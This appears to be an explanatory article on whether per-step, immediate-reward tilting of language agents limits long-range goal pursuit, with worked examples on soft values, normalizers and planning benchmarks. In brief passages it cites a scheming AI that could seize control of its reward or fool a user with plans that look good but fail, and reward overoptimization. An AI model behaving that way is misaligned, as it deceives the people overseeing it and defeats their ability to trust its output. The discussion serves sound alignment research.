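# Does short-sighted step-by-step tilting limit how strongly language agents pursue long-range goals?

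## What does it mean to tilt an agent's choices step by step?

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps and reads the result of each action before taking the next. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and programs that search the web, fill in forms or send email for a user. Developers can steer such an agent without retraining it by tilting its choices, which means scoring the options at each choice and shifting probability towards the ones with higher scores.

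Researchers disagree about agents that score each choice only by its immediate results. Some hold that such an agent cannot pursue a distant goal coherently, because the score doesn't favor early moves whose benefits come later. Others reply that foresight can come from elsewhere, and that many small nudges over a long run can add up to strong pursuit of a goal. Much depends on what the score measures and whether other parts of the system account for later outcomes.

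### An agent that buys a train ticket

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket to a cousin's wedding. The agent can search timetables, open the user's calendar, read the fare conditions, fill in the passenger's details and pay. An *episode* is one complete run, from the request to the confirmation page or the failed payment.

A *step* is one choice that a designer scores and tilts. It may be a token (a word or word fragment), a block of text, or a whole action such as opening the calendar. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a study of sampling from a language model under the guidance of a scorer, treats a step as a single token or a chunk of tokens. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method from Google DeepMind, a step ends when the environment returns a reward or a response that the agent could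 take into account. An agent that writes 300 tokens before it clicks "pay" has taken one step by MONA's definition and 300 if each token is a step. In the ticket example, a step is a whole action.

The *base policy* is the model's distribution over choices before any tilting. After finding a train, the model might go straight to payment in half its runs and open the calendar to check the date in the other half. A *reward* is a number the developer assigns to what the agent does. The developer might give 1 for an action that visibly advances the purchase, 0 for any other action, and 10 at the end if the ticket is valid on the day of the wedding. The *total reward* is the sum of these numbers over the episode.

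### One step by hand

*Tilting* multiplies the base probability of each choice by exp(score/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{\mathrm{score}(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a' \mid s)\,e^{\mathrm{score}(s,a')/\beta}$$

Here s is the agent's situation, a is a possible action, π₀ is the base policy and Z(s) is the *local normalizer*. The tilt is stronger when the positive number β is smaller. If an action's score is only its own reward, the procedure is called *immediate-reward tilting*.

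When the agent has found a train, going to payment earns 1 now and opening the calendar earns 0. Each has a base probability of 0.5, and β is 1. Multiplying the base probabilities by e¹ = 2.718 and e⁰ = 1 gives 1.359 and 0.5. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.859, gives probabilities of 0.731 for payment and 0.269 for the calendar, so the odds of choosing payment rise from even to 2.718 to 1. With β = 5, the tilt is slight, at 0.550 to 0.450. With β = 0.5, the probability of payment is 0.881. With β = 0.1, it exceeds 0.9999, so the agent almost always takes the highest-scoring option.

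Adding the same constant to every score in a situation doesn't change the tilted probabilities, because dividing by Z cancels it. If the base policy gives a choice zero probability, its probability stays zero at any β, so tilting can only reweight choices the base policy could already make.

### Distance moved and progress made

*KL divergence* measures how far a tilted distribution has moved from the base policy. It is the average of ln(tilted probability / base probability) over the choices, weighted by their tilted probabilities. In the example this is 0.731 × ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 × ln(0.269/0.5), or 0.111 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Forcing the agent to go to payment every time would give a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

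KL divergence also explains the exponential in the formula. Developers who train a model against a reward usually want more reward without damaging what the model already does well, so they maximize expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, as Rohatgi and colleagues describe. The tilted distribution is the exact maximizer of this quantity. At β = 1 it scores 0.731 − 0.111 = 0.620, while leaving the agent unchanged scores 0.5 and always paying scores 1 − 0.693 = 0.307.

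*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, for this optimal tilt, the sum of two KL divergences, from tilted to base and from base to tilted, fully determines the gain in reward. In the ticket example, the divergences are 0.111 and 0.120, and their sum of 0.231 equals the rise in expected reward from 0.5 to 0.731.

That reward, however, is the one in the score, and a higher reward does not necessarily mean the agent has come closer to the user's goal. Measuring that requires *optimization power*, the log of the factor by which steering raises the probability of reaching a stated goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the idea in *Measuring Optimization Power*, using bits to measure how small a share of all possible outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review, replaces the plain count with a default distribution over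 what would have happened without the optimizer. Achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes is then worth two bits, because an outcome at least that good had a default chance of one in four. The natural default for a tilted agent is the base policy.

Suppose the agent gets a ticket for the right day only in runs where it opens the calendar, and the tilt affects nothing but that choice. The tilt's optimization power is ln(0.731/0.5), or +0.380 nats, towards reaching the payment page quickly and ln(0.269/0.5), or −0.620 nats, towards getting to the wedding. Its KL divergence is 0.111 nats for both goals because the tilt is the same.

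An agent can also move far from its base policy without affecting any goal. If it began to write every form entry in capital letters, its KL divergence from the base policy would grow with each token, but its chance of buying the right ticket would stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that some changes to a policy raise KL without raising reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. In its experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from the base policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. The paper therefore warns against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimize.

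*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a bound under which the improvement in expected true reward grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1, the textbook bound is the square root of half the KL divergence. In the ticket example, it allows a gain of 0.236, and the actual gain is 0.231. This upper bound does not guarantee any improvement, however. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats measured reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls off slowly, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high measured reward with about the same true utility as the base policy, even under a KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, optimizing under the same penalty does raise true utility.

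### Three things called "myopic"

Much of the dispute comes from sliding between three uses of one word.

A *myopic score* depends only on immediate reward. Myopia here is a property of the number that goes into the tilting formula, so one can verify it without looking inside the model. The ticket agent's score is myopic because the calendar check scores 0 no matter how much it would save later.

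*Myopic training* adjusts the model's weights to increase only immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus later rewards, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. Farquhar and colleagues describe myopic optimization as the same procedure with γ = 0. Its opposite, *outcome-based training*, uses the result of the episode to change the probability of earlier actions. Either kind of training produces a different base policy, which may then run without a scorer.

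A *myopic model* does not represent what might happen after the present step. The 2023 essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this cognitive myopia and argues that ordinary language models do not have it, although developers first train them only to predict text. For example, a model can better predict the next move in the record of a chess game if it works out how the opponent would reply.

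An agent can have some of these properties without the others. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that values only current reward presses it even if it predicts the loss perfectly (setting aside some exotic cases, such as an agent unsure which point in time it occupies). Such an agent combines far-sighted prediction with a myopic objective. MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, uses myopic training, but the reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, so the agent can learn to take steps that bring later benefits. They add that a myopically trained agent may behave coherently over long stretches even without this estimate, much as next-token predictors write coherent paragraphs.

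The score and the model's planning are separate things, so we cannot infer from a myopic score that the agent does not plan, or from evidence of planning inside a model that a short-sighted score has no drawbacks. From here on, "myopic" on its own describes the score, and we always write "myopic training" in full.

### The two positions

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-wise choice is the wrong kind of procedure for long tasks. They model the agent as a greedy policy that takes the action with the highest local score in each state, which is tilting in the limit as β goes to zero. They say ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it acts, is also greedy because the model picks whichever next step looks most plausible now. An action can look best locally and still lead to a region with no good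 way out, and the damage shows only after the agent has committed itself. They argue that better local reasoning does not fix this. On this view, the ticket agent may reason flawlessly about the payment form and still pay for the wrong day. Beam search does not fix it either, they argue, because it keeps several partial runs going but still ranks them by accumulated local scores. They hold that coherent planning requires *lookahead*, in which the agent judges a choice by simulating what would follow it. The agent must also use the value of simulated outcomes to revise its assessment of earlier decisions, and commit only to the next action before planning again.

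The opposing view attributes far-sightedness to the model, scorer and world as a whole system. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year, but doesn't know how. The user's AI seeks only reward for the plan or next step it has just produced. If the user can recognize good next steps, the AI's best way to earn that reward is to keep proposing steps that really do lead to the billion, adapting as circumstances change. The system then optimizes for a long-range goal even though each choice aims only at immediate approval. Carlsmith adds that the AI must be unable to seize control of the reward and the user must be hard to fool, since otherwise the AI will produce plans that look good but don't work. Others who hold this view point to learned estimates of future value, planning in chain-of-thought, and feedback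 from the environment as ways for small local choices to accumulate.

### Where foresight could come from

If an agent with a one-step rule acts as though the future mattered, the future must have entered somewhere. There are five candidates.

| Source | How later events come to affect the present choice | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | The model already favours moves that tend to work out | It opens the calendar in 99 runs out of 100 before any tilt |
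| Score | The score includes an estimate of later reward, from a learned model or an overseer | The scorer rates the calendar check highly because a ticket for the wrong day is useless |
| Lookahead | The agent or a separate program simulates what would follow each option | A planner plays out both options as far as the confirmation page |
| Environment | Results of earlier actions make a good next step easier to find | The booking site displays a warning about the travel date |
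| Training | Outcome-based training raises the probability of early actions in successful episodes | Past successes have made the calendar check more likely |

The categories overlap. Training works by changing the base policy, so the effects of training and the base policy look identical at the moment of choice and differ only in their history. A plan written in chain-of-thought could count as output of the base policy, or as lookahead if the model compares imagined consequences.

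A short-sighted score can have little effect on a base policy that already strongly favors an action. If the model opens the calendar with probability 0.99, the tilt that lowered an undecided agent's probability to 0.269 lowers this one's only to 0.973. The loss is small over one step, but a long episode may contain hundreds of such steps.

Designers have the most freedom in choosing the score, and they have an exact standard to aim for. *Whole-episode tilting* multiplies the probability of each complete episode by exp(total reward/β) and renormalizes once, so the reward of 10 for a valid ticket affects the probability of every action that led to it. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for a model that generates text and receives nothing back from an environment, step-by-step choices exactly reproduce this distribution when the score is the *soft value*, which is β times the log of the base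 policy's average of exp(future reward/β) from a given state.

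## When do step-by-step tilts add up to a tilt of the whole episode?

Whole-episode tilting rescales probabilities once, but step-by-step tilting rescales them at every choice, and each of these rescalings can discard information about how promising the agent's situation is. An example with three possible episodes shows what information is lost and which score restores it.

### A small reward now or a larger one later

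Suppose an agent begins an episode by choosing between "quick" and "prepare", each with a base probability of 0.5. Quick gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Prepare gives no reward and leads to a choice between "finish", which gives a reward of 3, and "idle", which gives 0. These also have base probabilities of 0.5 each. Only the agent's choices are random, and β is 1.

The base probabilities of the complete episodes are 0.5 for quick, 0.25 for preparing and finishing, and 0.25 for preparing and idling. Whole-episode tilting multiplies these by e¹, e³ and e⁰, which gives weights of 1.359, 5.021 and 0.25. Dividing by their sum, 6.631, gives probabilities of 0.205, 0.757 and 0.038.

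At the start, the immediate rewards are 1 for quick and 0 for prepare, as in the ticket example, so immediate-reward tilting gives quick a probability of 0.731 and prepare 0.269. If the agent prepares, the next rewards are 3 for finishing and 0 for the alternative, so it finishes with probability 0.953. The probability of preparing and then finishing is therefore 0.269 × 0.953 = 0.256.

| | Base policy | Immediate-reward tilting | Whole-episode tilting |
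|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of preparing | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.795 |
| Chance of finishing, once prepared | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Chance of preparing and finishing | 0.25 | 0.256 | 0.757 |
| Expected reward | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.48 |

The two methods differ only in how likely the agent is to prepare. Once it has prepared, it finishes with the same probability under both. Immediate-reward tilting nearly doubles the chance of finishing from the prepared state but nearly halves the chance of preparing, so the overall chance of finishing stays close to the base policy's 0.25. Expected reward still rises, mostly because the agent collects the reward of 1 more often.

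### What the local normalizers remove

The probability of an episode under immediate-reward tilting is the product of its step probabilities. Each step contributes a base probability, an exponential of that step's reward, and a division by the local normalizer. Multiplying them together gives

$$P_{\mathrm{imm}}(\tau)=\frac{P_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{\prod_t Z(s_t)}$$

where τ is a complete episode, P₀(τ) is its base probability, R(τ) is its total reward and s_t is the agent's situation at step t. The numerator is exactly the weight that the episode has under whole-episode tilting. The difference lies in the denominator. Whole-episode tilting divides every episode by the same number, 6.631 in the example, while immediate-reward tilting divides each episode by the normalizers along its own path.

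At the start of the example, the normalizer is 0.5 × e + 0.5 = 1.859. After "prepare" it is 0.5 × e³ + 0.5 = 10.543. The quick episode has probability 1.359/1.859 = 0.731, and the episode that ends in "finish" has probability 5.021/(1.859 × 10.543) = 0.256. Every episode passes through the start, so dividing by 1.859 doesn't affect their relative odds. Only the episodes that begin with "prepare" are also divided by 10.543, which cuts the odds of preparing from 3.88:1 to 0.37:1.

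A local normalizer is large in situations where good options are readily available, so dividing by it removes the credit for reaching those situations. The reward of 3 can therefore shift probability from "idle" to "finish", but not from "quick" to "prepare".

Researchers in natural language processing met this problem well before anyone tilted language agents. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) writes the probability of a sentence as the same kind of product, with a score divided by a normalizer at each word. Such locally normalized models are popular because each normalizer sums over the vocabulary at one position, which takes less computation than summing over all possible sentences. *Globally Normalized Reader* (2017), which describes a question-answering system, cites earlier work showing that these models are weak at correcting previous mistakes. The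 system picks a sentence from a document, then the first word of the answer, then the last. If it normalized at each stage, the probabilities of the candidate first words in a badly chosen sentence would still sum to one, however poor the candidates were. The system therefore normalizes over complete search paths, so that poor words count against the sentence that contains them.

The same distortion arises without any reward. Many text generators delete the least likely words at each position and rescale the rest. Suppose the remaining words hold 90% of the probability after one opening and 45% after another. Rescaling at that position brings both back to 100%. This makes the second opening twice as likely, relative to the first, as it would be if the generator deleted every text that contains a deleted word and rescaled once. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) proves lower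 bounds on the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions for some language models. Power sampling also defines its target on complete texts, by raising each text's base probability to a power. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) extend this technique in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*.

### Adding the value of the next state

To restore the missing credit, a designer can add a number to each option's reward that reflects the state the option leads to. The right number is the soft value V, which the designer can compute by working backwards from the end of the episode:

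$$V(\mathrm{end})=0,\qquad V(s)=\beta\ln\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+V(s')}{\beta}\right)$$

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows action a. Unrolling the recursion gives the earlier definition of the soft value. If each option's score is r(s,a) + V(s′), the tilted policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{\exp\big((r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta\big)}{\exp\big(V(s)/\beta\big)}$$

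The local normalizer is now exp(V(s)/β), because the recursion defines V(s) as β times the log of that sum. Multiplying the steps of an episode therefore produces a chain of cancellations. The factor exp(V(s′)/β) in the numerator of one step is the normalizer in the denominator of the next. All that survives is

$$\prod_t \pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\frac{P_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{e^{V(s_1)/\beta}}$$

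The remaining denominator depends only on the starting state s₁, so it is the same for every episode. This is whole-episode tilting.

In the example, the soft value after "prepare" is ln 10.543, or 2.36. At the start, "quick" scores 1 + 0 and "prepare" scores 0 + 2.36. Multiplying the base probabilities by the exponentials of these scores gives 1.359 and 5.271, which add up to 6.631, the total weight of the three episodes. The agent prepares with probability 0.795 and then finishes with probability 0.953, so it does both with probability 0.757, the same as under whole-episode tilting.

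This result predates language models. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) studies an agent that steers a system away from its "passive dynamics", meaning what the system would do if left alone, and incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from them. The passive dynamics correspond to the base policy. The optimal choice gives each next state a probability equal to its passive probability times its "desirability", divided by a local normalizer. Desirability is the exponential of the soft value when the problem has rewards in place of penalties and β is 1. It satisfies a linear equation, so a standard solver can find it without searching over actions. One of Todorov's examples is a fair coin with a penalty of 1 for heads and none for tails. The calculation is the same as in the ticket example and gives heads a probability of 0.27.

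Todorov stresses that an agent can't find the best actions by minimizing immediate cost alone. But a value function summarizes everything relevant about the future in one number per state, so an agent that has one can act well by comparing only its present options. The number of steps an agent looks ahead is therefore a poor guide to how far-sighted its choices are.

*From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (Dai, Xie and Hovy, 2018) considers text generation in which every sequence has equal weight before tilting. It proves that token-by-token tilts multiply to give the sequence-level tilt if and only if each token's score equals the immediate gain in reward plus the soft value of the text so far. The "only if" part requires a convention that fixes the score at the end of a text, because constants added to the scores cancel.

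#### What the soft value measures

The soft value is usually higher than the average future reward. After "prepare", the base policy gets an average reward of 1.5, but the soft value is 2.36 because it accounts for the tilt at the next choice. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, describe the soft value as the highest achievable expected reward from a state after subtracting the KL penalty. From the prepared state, the tilted agent expects a reward of 2.86 and incurs a penalty of 0.50, which leaves 2.36. Zhou and colleagues criticize two earlier methods because they score options by the base policy's average reward, which does not generally produce the optimal tilted policy. In the example, scoring "prepare" at 1.5 would give a 0.593 chance of preparing and finishing, well above the 0.256 from immediate-reward tilting but well below the 0.757 from using the soft value.

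The soft value of a state also depends on how well the base policy can exploit it. If the base policy finished only one time in a hundred after preparing, the soft value there would fall to 0.17. Whole-episode tilting would then favor "quick" and prepare with a probability of only 0.305. The two options break even when the base policy finishes about 9% of the time after preparing. A stronger tilt can reverse the preference. At β = 0.25, the soft value after preparing is 1.85 even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of finishing, above the 1 for "quick". Whole-episode tilting thus weighs a high reward against how hard it is for the base policy to obtain. Todorov observes a related preference for error tolerance, in which states score better when there are several ways to succeed from them.

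#### When the rewards arrive

Whole-episode tilting depends only on each episode's total reward, while immediate-reward tilting also depends on which step the reward is attached to. Suppose the developer rewards preparing with 3, finishing with 0 and idling with −3. The totals are the same as before, but immediate-reward tilting now prepares and finishes with probability 0.839, higher than the 0.757 under whole-episode tilting. If the rewards are instead 2.36 for preparing, 0.64 for finishing and −2.36 for idling, immediate-reward tilting also gives 0.757, because the normalizer after "prepare" is now 1 and dividing by it has no effect.

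The soft value can therefore enter through the reward itself, so the label "immediate reward" is not very informative until the developer specifies when each reward arrives. At the other extreme, a developer might reward only the final result, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of a math problem where the reward is the correctness of the solution. Immediate-reward tilting then changes only the last step of the base policy.

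#### Tilting without soft values

Exact soft values usually take too much computation to be practical, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors in learned ones can build up over a long text. A developer can do without soft values by using *rejection sampling*, which draws complete episodes from the base policy and keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(total reward/β). In the example, the developer would always keep an episode worth 3, but would keep a quick one with probability e⁻² = 0.135 and an idle one with probability e⁻³ = 0.050. They would keep about one draw in three, and the kept episodes would follow the whole-episode tilt exactly.

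This method becomes impractical for long episodes. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the number of draws can double with each step, even if the tilt never more than doubles the probability of any single choice. For 100 steps, that is about 10³⁰ draws. Step-by-step tilting with exact soft values reaches the same distribution in one pass, with modest work at each step.

### When immediate rewards are enough

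Immediate-reward tilting matches whole-episode tilting when the product of the local normalizers is the same for every episode the base policy can produce. Equivalently, the options available at each choice must all lead to states with the same soft value. Adding that value to the scores then shifts them all by the same constant, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The quick/prepare example fails this condition because "quick" leads to a state with a soft value of 0 and "prepare" leads to one with a soft value of 2.36.

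The simplest case in which step-by-step tilts add up to a tilt of the whole episode is an episode with only one step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, describes the usual setting for training language models to reason as one prompt, one answer and an immediate reward. If the whole answer counts as one step, its immediate reward is also its total reward, so the two tilts are the same. But if each token counts as a step, the same answer becomes an episode of hundreds of steps with the reward at the end, and the two tilts can differ greatly.

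The two tilts also coincide when choices don't affect later opportunities. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a string of zeros and ones in which the base policy picks each symbol with equal probability and every 1 adds the same amount to the reward. With their choice of β, each 1 multiplies the string's weight by e. Each remaining position contributes the same factor, (1 + e)/2, to the value of continuing, whatever the agent has written so far. Tilting each symbol on its own reward gives every 1 a probability of 0.731, and multiplying the symbol probabilities across all positions gives exactly the whole-string tilt. Many problems in online learning, where an algorithm makes a series of decisions against unpredictable costs, have a similar structure. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Kullback–Leibler Control Cost* (Guan, Raginsky and Willett, 2014) describes the standard criterion for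 such problems as necessarily myopic, since past actions don't affect future costs.

Step-by-step tilts can add up to a tilt of the whole episode even if individual normalizers differ between episodes, as long as their products agree. Suppose an agent has two unrelated errands and can do them in either order. One errand offers better rewards, so its larger normalizer comes early in one ordering and late in the other. The product is the same in both, so immediate-reward tilting causes no distortion.

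Language agents with tools often break these conditions. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that their environments usually retain the effects of earlier events, so actions may be irreversible, and that rewards may come late. For example, deleting the only copy of a file changes what the agent can do later, while choosing between two synonyms in an email probably has little effect on it.

### When part of the outcome is luck

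The derivation so far assumes that an action fixes the next state. This assumption holds for plain text generation, where, as Zhou and colleagues explain, the next state is the existing text with a new token or block added. It often fails for agents, because an item on a website may sell out or a server may time out. Some work on text generation leaves this case out. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024), for example, omits calls to external tools "for notational simplicity".

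In a random environment, the probability of an episode depends on both the agent's choices and the environment's random outcomes. Tilting the whole episode therefore raises the probability of both good choices and good luck, but the agent controls only its choices.

Consider an agent that can buy a ticket now for a reward of 1 or wait for a sale, which the railway holds with probability 0.2. Waiting gives a reward of 3 if the sale happens and 0 if it doesn't, an average of 0.6. The base policy waits half the time, and β is 1. Tilting complete episodes gives a weight of 1.359 to buying now, 2.009 to waiting and getting the sale, and 0.4 to waiting without getting it. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the agent waits with probability 0.639, and the sale happens with probability 0.834 if it waits. The expected reward is 1.96.

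But the railway's sales policy is still 0.2. An agent that waits with probability 0.639 earns 0.74 on average, less than the 0.80 it would earn with no tilt.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces this error to the backward recursion. The recursion for whole-episode tilting combines the possible next states by taking the log of an average of exponentials:

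$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\ln \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[e^{V(s')/\beta}\right]$$

Q(s,a) is the full score of an option, and the expectation is over the environment's response. One excellent outcome can dominate this average even when terrible outcomes are more likely. In the ticket example, waiting scores 1.57. If missing the sale scored -100 instead of 0, waiting would still score 1.39, and the agent would still prefer it to buying now. Levine calls this behavior risk-seeking. The calculation treats the environment's probabilities as something the agent can change at a penalty, just as it can change its own.

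His correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the agent's choices move. With a base policy included, as Zhou and colleagues write it, the recursion becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\beta\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

The calculation still takes the log of an average of exponentials over the agent's own options, but it takes a plain average over the environment's responses. Waiting then scores 0.6, the agent waits with probability 0.401, and its expected reward is 0.84. If missing the sale gives a reward of −100, waiting scores −79.4 and the agent almost never waits.

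For a mild tilt, the error in the uncorrected score is roughly the variance of V(s′) across the environment's responses, divided by 2β. At β = 10, waiting scores 0.68 instead of the correct 0.6. The error grows as the tilt gets stronger, so a developer who uses a strong tilt has more reason to use the corrected recursion. When every possible response leads to a state of equal value, the two recursions give the same score.

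With the corrected scores, the soft values no longer cancel completely along an episode. Multiplying the steps, including the environment's own probabilities, leaves

$$P(\tau)=\frac{P_0(\tau)\,e^{(R(\tau)-L(\tau))/\beta}}{e^{V(s_1)/\beta}},\qquad L(\tau)=\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

L(τ) measures luck by adding up how far each response from the environment exceeded or fell short of what the agent could expect. The corrected policy in effect tilts each episode by its total reward minus its luck. If the agent waits and the sale happens, the reward is 3 and the luck is 2.4. If it waits and there is no sale, the reward is 0 and the luck is −0.6. Both episodes receive the same tilt of 0.6, so their relative odds stay at the railway's 1 to 4.

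In general, no choice of per-step scores can make an agent in a random environment reproduce whole-episode tilting. Levine shows that, among policies that keep the environment's transition probabilities fixed, the one given by the corrected recursion is closest to the whole-episode tilt in KL divergence. This policy also maximizes the same KL-penalized reward that justified the exponential for a single step.

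Todorov obtains an exact factorization even though his systems are random, because his agent chooses the transition probabilities directly. The agent can cause any transition that could happen by chance, and only those. He regards this as a significant limitation, since it excludes disturbances that the agent cannot influence. A language model writing text meets the condition because sampling from the model is the only source of randomness, but an agent using a booking site does not, because it cannot control whether seats are left.

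A tool-using agent alternates between these two conditions. The exact factorization holds while the agent writes a command token by token, and the plain average applies when the tool returns a response, which the agent doesn't control. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives recursive values and policies of this kind for models that receive external observations between turns. If the tool always returns the same result for the same command, as a calculator does, the average covers only one outcome and the exact factorization applies throughout.

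A developer can still tilt whole episodes in a random environment if they can throw away complete runs. They could run a coding agent many times in a sandbox and use rejection sampling on the finished runs, which would select for lucky test results as well as good decisions. This stops working once an action takes effect outside the sandbox, because the developer can't discard a payment or an email that has already gone out.

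The corrected recursion also needs the probabilities of the environment's responses, which an agent rarely has. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the effect of a tool-using agent's action is typically unknown and may also be random. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) identifies a shortcoming in Levine's framework on this point, because learning to control an unknown system is partly a problem of statistical inference about the system itself. Averaging over next states corrects for luck when the odds are known, but an agent that has never seen the railway hold a sale must first learn how often sales happen.

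## How much is lost by scoring only the immediate reward?

The KL-penalized reward that justifies tilting also gives an exact measure of what a worse method loses. When the environment involves no luck, whole-episode tilting achieves the maximum, the soft value V(s₁) of the starting state. Any other policy π falls short by β times its KL divergence from the whole-episode tilt π*:

$$V(s_1)-\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

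In the quick/prepare example with β = 1, the base policy scores 1.250 and whole-episode tilting scores 1.892. Immediate-reward tilting raises expected reward by 0.250 but moves 0.246 nats away from the base policy, so it scores 1.254, which is less than 1% of the improvement from whole-episode tilting. In the string of zeros and ones, where every symbol earns its own reward, immediate-reward tilting achieves the full improvement. How much is lost therefore depends on which of these examples an agent's task resembles.

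### A trap for any fixed score

Wang and colleagues argue that long tasks contain many situations like the first example. They study deterministic environments in which the agent knows what each action does, so failures can't be due to bad luck or missing information.

They prove that if a score ranks one action above another in some state, there is an environment where their greedy agent earns nothing and the best policy earns an arbitrarily large reward. The proof needs only two steps. Suppose the ticket agent's score ranks paying above opening the calendar, and neither action earns a reward by itself. Either way, the agent then has one action left. That action earns 0 after paying, because the ticket is for the wrong day, and M after opening the calendar. The agent pays and finishes with 0, however large M is.

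Beam search fails in a version of the same trap with more useless actions. If the beam keeps B partial episodes, Wang and colleagues give it B + 1 useless actions that score 1 and one good action that scores 0, so the beam drops the good action at the first step. An agent that simulates each option one step further avoids both traps, because it finds the reward M before choosing an action.

These proofs concern an agent that always takes the top score, and a tilted agent does somewhat better. If paying scores 1, opening the calendar scores 0 and M is 10, the results are:

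| Rule | Chance of opening the calendar | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the top score | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt on the same scores, β = 1 | 0.269 | 2.69 |
| Base policy | 0.5 | 5 |
| Whole-episode tilting | above 0.9999 | almost 10 |

Tilting raises the return from zero to a fixed fraction of M, but the gap to M still grows without limit as M increases. More generally, if the scores at each step differ by at most Δ, a tilt leaves every action at least exp(−Δ/β) of its base probability. Over n steps, every path keeps at least exp(−nΔ/β) of its base probability. This bound is reassuring only when the tilt is mild or the traps are few. Under the base policy, an agent that must avoid ten such traps in a row succeeds about once in 1,000 runs. Tilting preserves 60% of that chance at β = 10 but only 0.2% at β = 1.

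The scores in the proof also aren't immediate rewards. Paying and opening the calendar both earn 0 at first, so immediate-reward tilting would leave the base policy's even odds unchanged. The loss comes from a score that favors paying on other grounds, such as how plausible it looks as a next step. An environment that traps immediate-reward tilting would have to give some immediate reward for the wrong action.

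A more basic limit is that Wang and colleagues choose the environment after fixing the score. An agent would do perfectly in the same environment if its score ranked the calendar first, as immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state does. The propositions therefore show that no fixed score is safe in every environment. They don't show how often real tasks contain traps, or that choosing one step at a time prevents an agent from acting well.

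Lookahead has the same weakness. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues consider an agent that counts only the rewards of the next k steps. They put each important reward just beyond that window. Over an episode of H steps, the agent misses ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ of these rewards. With a window of 3 steps and an episode of 100 steps, it misses 24.

### Traps in question answering and household tasks

To see whether such traps matter in practice, Wang and colleagues tested agents on knowledge graphs, which are databases that link entities by labelled relations. The agent starts at an entity named in a question and follows one relation at a time towards the answer. For each question, the researchers supplied part of the graph that always contained a valid path. They compared four ways of choosing the next relation, keeping the language model and the rest of the agent the same.

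The single-step agent follows the relation with the best local score, and beam search keeps eight partial paths. The lookahead agent sums the same local scores over two steps. FLARE, the researchers' planner, considers up to eight actions and runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each. A language model compares the simulated paths, and FLARE assigns each path's rating to every action on it. It then takes the best-rated next action and plans again.

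| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on CWQ | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| First choice is a trap | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovery after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

CWQ is a set of questions that typically need two to four relations. Its row averages over four language models and two agent designs, and the other rows combine CWQ with two similar sets, WebQSP and GrailQA. With one of the two designs, Llama 8B with FLARE answered 73.9% of the CWQ questions, while the much larger GPT-4o, choosing one step at a time, answered 68.6%.

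The researchers also tested the agents with a forced first action. The single-step, beam and lookahead agents performed about equally well when that action was correct, and all three failed when it was a trap, so most of the loss came from a single early decision.

The lookahead agent scored 6.7 points higher than the single-step agent on CWQ. Both use the same local scores, so this difference is the best estimate here of what an agent loses by ignoring later steps. FLARE scored another 5.3 points higher, which reflects deeper search, more computation and a different judge. Lookahead doesn't always help. On GrailQA, with one agent design, it scored slightly below beam search for all four language models.

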